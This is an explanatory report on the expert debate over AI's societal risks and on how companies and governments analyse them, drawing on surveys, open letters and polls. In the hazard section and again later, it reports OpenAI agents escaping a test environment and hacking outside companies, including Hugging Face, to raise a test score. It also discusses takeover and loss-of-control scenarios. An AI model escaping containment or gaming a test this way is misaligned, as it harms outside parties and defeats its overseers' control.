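# Public understanding of the expert debate on AI's impact, and risk analysis in companies and governments

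## What the debate is about and what risk analysis means

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these systems, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. In the expert debate, AI researchers, forecasters and social scientists disagree about how large the effects on society will be, how likely they are and how soon they will come. The public knows only part of this debate, as do many of the directors, ministers and regulators whose job is to prepare for harm. Those preparing for harm have methods that engineers, insurers and emergency planners developed for other dangers, though how far these methods apply to AI is a separate question.

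### The questions that divide experts

Much of the disagreement begins with how capable AI will become, and how soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects fast progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Yet in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had conceded that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined.

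Part of the disagreement over AI's capabilities is technical and predates today's systems. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, publicly debated how much specialised information engineers must build into an AI system and how much it can learn for itself. AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, a chapter of the 2021 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, mentions the debate. More data and computing power may keep producing gains if learning from data is enough, but otherwise progress will depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

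Experts who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree about which harms matter most. The AI100 panel listed discrimination, economic inequality, the replacement of workers, surveillance and manipulation. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Researchers can count the people harmed by an unfair hiring algorithm, but they have no past cases of human extinction to study. Experts who rank extinction first argue from the scale of the harm. Extinction is the most extreme catastrophic risk, a category that covers harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of vital systems.

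Whether people can keep control of advanced AI is a separate question, which arises from how developers make these systems. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, shapes a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well. Developers cannot reliably predict from those settings what the model will do in a new situation. The problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend is called alignment. Some researchers think developers are not on track to solve it before AI surpasses people at most intellectual work, and a few conclude that development should halt. Amodei (2026) disagreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that careful training, inspection of a model's inner workings and a readiness to hold it back could make the risks very small, though never zero.

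Experts also differ on how quickly society can adapt. An economy may absorb a change over thirty years that would wreck careers and institutions if it happened in five. Experts' views on this do not always match their views on AI's capabilities. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu as a noted sceptic about AI and productivity, but also reported that he thinks a 10 percent displacement of jobs within the next decade is likely. Sorting experts into optimists and pessimists, or into believers and doubters, would therefore misrepresent his position.

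### Awareness, concern and understanding

Awareness means having heard of a claimed risk. Concern means being worried about a risk, whatever one knows of it. Understanding means knowing what the main expert positions are, what supports them and how widely experts hold each one. A woman who has heard that AI could cause human extinction and is frightened by the thought has awareness and concern, but she lacks understanding if she cannot say how many AI researchers share her fear or why they do.

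Her neighbour may be able to explain the positions in detail and still not be worried, in which case he has understanding without concern. The definition doesn't imply that either of them is right about the risk itself, since experts who fully understand one another still disagree.

Opinion polls make it easy to confuse worry about AI with understanding of the expert debate. Pollsters often ask people how worried they are, and public worry about AI rose sharply in 2026, but that rise alone is not evidence that more people could describe the debate. The distinction also matters for anyone who wants to improve public understanding, because another warning adds little for people who have already heard and believed it. They need to know the experts' reasons and the range of their opinions.

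The AI100 panel found that public awareness of AI can be patchy. People associated AI with voice assistants and future breakthroughs in health and transport, but much less with the spam filters, translation and navigation they used every day. The panel added that the public cannot always tell which harms come from AI and which come from online platforms' business models or from simpler software without AI. People can therefore be mistaken about the cause of a problem they are right to worry about, and polls that treat "AI" as a single topic will not detect this.

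### Hazard, risk and risk analysis

Risk analysts distinguish between hazards and risks, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be.

An incident from 2026 illustrates the difference between a hazard and a risk. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they had hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The hazard here is a group of agents that can break into computers and will do so to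 raise a test score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This describes a hazard, its potential severity and a time frame, but it is not yet a full description of a risk because it doesn't include a probability.

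Analysts need to report both the likelihood and the severity of a risk, because multiplying them into one number hides a difference that is usually decisive for catastrophic risks. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion and a certain loss of $2 billion both come to $2 billion. A large state could bear the certain loss every year, but the rare one might bring down its banks or its power supply.

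Risk analysis is structured work on what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what would reduce the risk. For the escaped agents, it would mean listing the ways out of a test environment, estimating how often agents would find and use them, tracing the damage that could follow outside, and comparing remedies such as tighter isolation or weaker permissions. The term has a narrower meaning in ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management. There, risk analysis is the second of three steps in risk assessment, after identifying risks and before evaluating the results against criteria. Reducing a risk comes afterwards and is called treatment. This report uses "risk analysis" in the wider sense, which covers all of these steps, including treatment.

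The hard part of risk analysis for advanced AI is estimating likelihood. A motor insurer has records of millions of drivers, and two actuaries using the same records will arrive at similar figures. Nobody has such records for a loss of control over AI. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on probabilities or on the model for estimating them. Disagreement about the model is the greater difficulty. One expert extends the trend of recent AI progress, while another reasons from how slowly earlier technologies spread, and more of the data each prefers may not reduce their disagreement.

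In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The AI100 panel had made a related point five years earlier, when it described the idea that technology shapes society independently of human choices as a dangerous illusion. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he runs a company that builds AI systems, but the logic does not depend on him. A probability of catastrophe means little unless readers know which safeguards the expert assumed. Two experts who both answer "5 percent" may disagree completely if one assumes strict regulation and the other assumes none.

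Risk analysis is still possible under deep uncertainty, though the uncertainty changes what one can reasonably expect from it. Expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates, at least shows how much experts disagree and why. An organisation can also set a risk threshold, which is a level or sign of risk at which it commits in advance to taking a specific action, so that it can act without first settling the whole debate.

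The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. Amodei stressed the danger of waiting in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wrote that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can easily spend four years on one law. However, early rules rest on guesses about systems that do not exist yet, and wrong guesses waste money and damage credibility.

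### Why the two subjects belong together

An invented example shows how public knowledge of a scientific debate relates to risk analysis. Five experts estimate the chance that AI causes a particular disaster within twenty years at 0.1, 0.1, 1, 10 and 20 percent.

A company board that has met only one of the five will use that person's number in its plans. The number may be two hundred times larger or smaller depending on whom the board invited, and the board won't know this. This can happen even when the board has an excellent procedure. Many companies use the three lines model, which divides risk work between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and independent internal auditors, but none of these people can correct for opinions they haven't heard.

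Suppose a ministry's officials have heard all five experts but have no method for weighing their answers. If an official averages the answers, the risk is about 6 percent. If she takes the middle answer, it is 1 percent. She may also go with whoever spoke best. The choice could change where AI ranks in a national risk assessment, the periodic ranking of emergencies a country could face, which governments often publish as a risk register. To choose, she has to ask why the experts differ, what each assumed about safeguards, and whether a measure would be worth its cost at both 1 percent and 6 percent. Those are questions of risk analysis, and knowing the range of opinion doesn't answer them.

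### From a quiet profession to public warnings

The public's distance from the debate is partly due to how researchers communicate. "AI researchers have not been as engaged publicly as they need to be," the AI100 panel wrote in 2021. The panel thought their communication focused on new methods, applications and progress towards general intelligence, and reached too narrow an audience. It offered as a model climate scientists, who had also been reluctant to talk to policymakers and the media until it became clear that they could not make progress otherwise. The panel also admitted that nobody had yet established which forms of engagement work, and it warned educators against pretending there is a single neutral view of AI.

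In March 2023, many researchers addressed the public in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

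The other letter was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. LeCun, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not, as IT Brew noted in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

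The statement was well suited to spreading awareness but could do very little for understanding. It gave no reasons, and its signatures, about 350 at the start, show that serious people hold the view but not what share of the field agrees. Estimating that share requires surveys of experts.

In 2026 the calls came from inside the laboratories, and their wording changed from pausing to pacing. A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge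 international coordination to pace automated research*). They argued that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (passage reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline, in which each laboratory may prefer that all go slower but loses ground if it is the only one to do so.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a worldwide agreement. He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so the laboratories would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months.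 The signatories of the 2023 letter had proposed using that time for audits, protocols and new regulators. The two sides disagreed less about whether AI was dangerous than about whether to spend the time studying models or building institutions.

Suspicion of the companies' motives also returned. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published in The Conversation, asked whether they wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The question is fair, because a slowdown that kept the leading companies ahead would benefit them. The suspicion applies less to state legislators, who don't sell AI models. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development, and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

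AI companies' actions are better evidence than their essays, and so far those actions are mixed. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Later that month, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and again rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went beyond the question of speed and argued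 for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people.

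## What AI experts agree and disagree about

Most of the researchers who called for a slower pace in 2026 work at a few companies. Thousands of others publish on AI, and many have different worries or expect slower change. Four positions dominate the debate, though some researchers hold two or three.

### Loss of control as a near danger

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported him as saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

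Others gave numbers, several of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures do not form a range because the three men were answering different questions. People who speak up after a colleague resigns are also not a random sample of their profession.

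The reasoning behind such fears is easier to assess than the numbers. On 28 September, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warned in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They have more than twenty co-authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. LeCun took no part, HotNews.ro noted in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

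Chan and colleagues start from company reports, such as Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These AI researchers would build better successors, which would in turn do better research. People might have little oversight of this work, and a system far more capable than humans could permanently escape their control. The paper also warns that pandemics, cyberattacks and job losses could arrive faster than society can adapt, and that a company or state with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one.

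Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much better each generation of AI is at research and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement doubles the speed of research and the first takes a year. If each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and the endless series of improvements takes four years in total. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and progress keeps slowing. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome such frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary.

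InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers also concede that a shortage of hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Tasks that resist automation can greatly limit the overall speedup. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is steep, but on this arithmetic it has not yet sped up research very much.

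Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the idea of intelligence behind these forecasts. Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* as arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will pass the human level. That is a fair answer to Pinker's doubts about measuring intelligence, but it doesn't address the need for experiments, since a million AI researchers waiting for the same chips to finish the same training runs would not be a million times as productive as one.

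CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. The two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works, so there is deep uncertainty about which model is right, as well as which numbers to use in it. New data may therefore not settle the disagreement, and explosive progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

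### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the main alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think AI is important, comparing it with electricity and the internet, but they expect it to change society only as fast as people and institutions can change. Someone has to turn a laboratory method into a product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. In fields where mistakes can kill people, regulation and professional caution slow adoption further.

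Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence by itself gives a system power over people. They argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and that audits, monitoring and restricted permissions can limit that power. They want governments to make society resilient to many kinds of harm. They think drastic measures against a single imagined catastrophe would concentrate power in a few companies and states.

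The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and checks their forecasts over time. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Such an effect would be enormous, but it would have precedents. The median expert also expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. However, the experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was by 2040 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, a quarter of the panel said 81 percent or more and another quarter said 30 percent or less.

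Some dangers can arise before AI spreads through society, which weakens the argument that slow adoption will limit harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company's own test, with no customer involved. AI developers also face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than hospitals or courts do, because they are their own customers. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about loss of control.

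### Present harms as the priority

Some researchers think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI already harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The researchers object that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate, and that AI safety researchers have put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. Their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives the argument some support. From a list of possible negative effects, respondents most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, which were also the top three in a survey of the British public.

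Present harms are easier to study than future ones, and researchers can test whether a remedy works, but future harms could still be large. The two also overlap. Cybercrime is a present harm, and a cyberattack on a country's power supply could be a catastrophe, so a company that secures its models against criminals may be reducing both risks.

### Language models as a dead end

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is partly about technique. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said scaling up large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise thinks the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported that some sceptics blame the structure of language models for this limit,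 while others blame the way developers train them. Both groups are convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient these models lack. But scaling has kept working so far, and Transformer found little hard evidence that it will stop soon.

Many researchers share the doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, after the year's fastest advances. Even then, 52.4 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3 percent thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc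 al AI*. With so few respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

LeCun's doubts about language models are separate from his view that AI is safe, though the two are easy to confuse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that he considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Someone who accepts LeCun's technical argument can still expect another method to succeed within ten years, and can also worry about what agents well below human level might do with stolen passwords.

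### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe), has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 of them in October 2023. In one version of its best-known question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts worded the question four ways, and depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent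 chance, DailyAI reported.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, all of whom had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. They answered before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed since.

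Other studies define disaster differently. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, an Insider.gr article that recounts a Bloomberg article in Greek, drew on the institute's surveys to conclude that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3 percent.

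That last figure comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which is mainly about a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the study, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The MIT researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the result is not a forecast of extinction.

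Field's survey of 111 experts is much smaller, but he asked about the reasons for their views. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent said that such risks are generally overstated. The answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. He writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of the term, but in his detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent or so knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

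The experts who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. People who already worry about AI also have a reason to read about it, so their worry may have led them to the concept. Field had his respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about the dangers of technology, and found no clear change in their views. One short text is a weak test of his explanation, but the result doesn't support it.

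### Why 3 percent and a third can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues reported that only 3 percent of AI researchers prioritise existential risks. Shortening this to "3 percent of AI researchers worry about extinction" makes it seem to contradict AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which more than a third of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The two surveys sampled different people, but the difference in wording matters more, because a researcher can give extremely bad outcomes a 10 percent chance and still prioritise other risks.

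In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The team assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers. Alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) were separate categories, so a researcher's answer that people might lose control of AI might not be counted under "existential risk". Together the four categories cover at most 10.4 percent of answers, and less if some answers were in more than one.

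Malicious use was the most common answer, at only 10.6 percent, but that does not mean nearly 90 percent of AI researchers are unworried about criminals using AI.

A computer scientist might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and also be certain that fake videos will disrupt her country's next election. If O'Donovan's team asked for her greatest worry, she would name fake videos, because that harm is close and certain. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, she would say 10 percent. She could therefore, without contradicting herself, be among the 97 percent who did not name existential risk in the first survey and among those who gave it at least a 10 percent chance in the second.

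Even within a single sample, experts can appear more or less worried depending on the question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, but only 46 percent called a powerful AI with badly set goals a matter of substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi found a similar pattern in the 2023 results puzzling, and wrote that a 10 percent chance of extinction would, and did, make him extremely concerned. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts asked about concern over the next thirty years but set no time limit for extinction. In the MIT study, too, the experts rated most of the risks above 10 percent, but no single risk appeared on more than 26.8 percent of their lists of top three concerns.

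Each method has its own bias. When people are asked to name one worry, they say what comes to mind first, which doesn't show how likely they think other dangers are. People asked for a probability will give one even if they have never thought about the question. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, which they think hides uncertainty and diversity of opinion. AI Impacts responds to criticism of its methods in its *FAQ* and attributes much of that criticism to misunderstandings.

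O'Donovan and colleagues also read too much into their result. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as potential superintelligence, but 51 percent of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed.

### Who counts as an expert

Surveys of AI experts sample different groups. AI Impacts counts people as experts if they have published in a leading AI venue. It probably reaches too few people at the frontier companies, which publish less and less in those venues. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted people who had written AI papers posted online, including scientists from other fields who only use AI, and 77 percent of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The MIT researchers included policy advisers in their sample. Field included graduate students and recruited most of his safety researchers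 through the fellowship that funded his study. The Pew Research Center used another sample of AI experts to compare with the public.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey and in those by Field and O'Donovan's team, at most about one in ten of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. In an extreme case, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a version of AI Impacts' question was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. These people had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, although the wording and the year also differed.

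Knowing how to build AI helps answer only some questions about its effects on society. Researchers at AI companies often work with new models before the public sees them and know how those models behave in tests, but they don't learn from this work how quickly a hospital can reorganise its wards or whether displaced accountants will find other jobs. Economists, historians and sociologists have studied these questions for longer. A forecast of catastrophe usually requires both kinds of knowledge, because it combines a claim about what a system will do with a claim about how people will fail to stop it.

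O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an idea from sociology that people who work directly on a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. They see support for this in their results, but they compared researchers with the general public. A proper test would need to include the executives, investors and commentators who stand between the two.

### Is there a scientific consensus?

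The claim that there is a scientific consensus on the danger of AI combines several premises, and experts do not support them equally.

| Premise | How experts answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI can match people at most intellectual work | 3.9 percent in the Cybernews poll thought AGI impossible (Playtech) | Broad |
| This will happen within a few decades | Median date of 2042 or 2098, depending on the question (Portfolio) | Unclear |
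| Current methods are enough | 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI (Field) | Most doubt it |
| Advanced AI will resist control | 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge; 35 percent thought people can always switch off a misbehaving AI (Field) | Divided |
| The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least 10 percent | 51 percent gave such an estimate (Portfolio) | Divided |
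| The risk deserves more research | 72 percent wanted more AI safety research (Portfolio) | Broad |
| Development should slow down | 34 percent preferred a slower pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a faster one (Portfolio) | Divided |

The two dates in the second row come from the same survey. AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when all occupations could be automated. The answers were 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but it means that any single year a headline gives for human-level AI depends heavily on which question the journalist picked.

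AI experts broadly agree that catastrophic risk from AI deserves serious research. The evidence doesn't show that they agree catastrophe is likely or near, or that they have dismissed the danger. Even 72 percent in a survey is only a count of opinions, whereas the consensus on climate change also rests on decades of measurements and on models that scientists can check against them. Research on future AI systems has much less of either, which is one reason for official assessments such as the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's scientific panel. Whether probabilities this uncertain can guide policy is a separate question.

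The public debate also obscures how many experts see both great promise and great danger in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. In their own survey, 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and fewer than 1 percent thought it could not benefit people at all. Nearly all sides also accept that criminals will misuse AI and that AI already speeds up some AI development.

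Some of these experts also agree on a practical need for better evidence about AI. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems carry out and how fast capabilities are growing. CSET sees value in better access to such indicators, although it found no consensus on where the trend leads. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that an explosion is coming, also want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong.

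## What the public knows and fears

Polls from 2026 show that the public is aware of AI's risks and concerned about them, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked most often. Almost nobody has tested how well the public understands those risks, so the complaint that people don't grasp them could still be right in that sense.

### Awareness

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 76 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about it and 5 percent had heard nothing. But even people who often hear about AI may not have heard that it might be dangerous.

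One series of surveys on awareness of extinction risk from AI goes back to December 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the danger to be better known, asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts respondents as aware if they name AI or something close to it, such as robots or computers, but not if they only say "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents have to think of it themselves.

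The share who did so rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It was 34 percent in the latest survey, which the Existential Risk Observatory ran after the incidents of summer 2026.

The samples are small, at about 300 US adults, and come from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the step from 12 to 15 percent could be chance, though the ten-point rise since December 2025 probably isn't. The level is less certain than the trend, because people who take online surveys for money may know more about AI than the general public. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful. It warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves.

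The method can also miss people who are aware. Someone may know the argument that AI could wipe out humanity and still choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as the three likeliest causes of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 US citizens pick up to three likely causes from a list, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Readers raised this objection to the Observatory's December results, and the author accepted the logic but doubted that it made much difference. It does make a difference if awareness is defined as having heard of a claimed risk, because the series counts only people who rank AI among the likeliest causes of extinction, and more people must have heard the claim.

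A Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that it is much higher. The poll, which ended on 20 September 2026, surveyed 1,277 US adults online and had a margin of error of three points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even if a third of them were exaggerating, nearly half of Americans would have known about the companies' call.

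### Concern

Among the same Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown would be good, and 13 percent said it would be bad. Only 39 percent called AI's current impact on society negative, while 11 percent called it positive and the other half were unsure or didn't answer.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it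 extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

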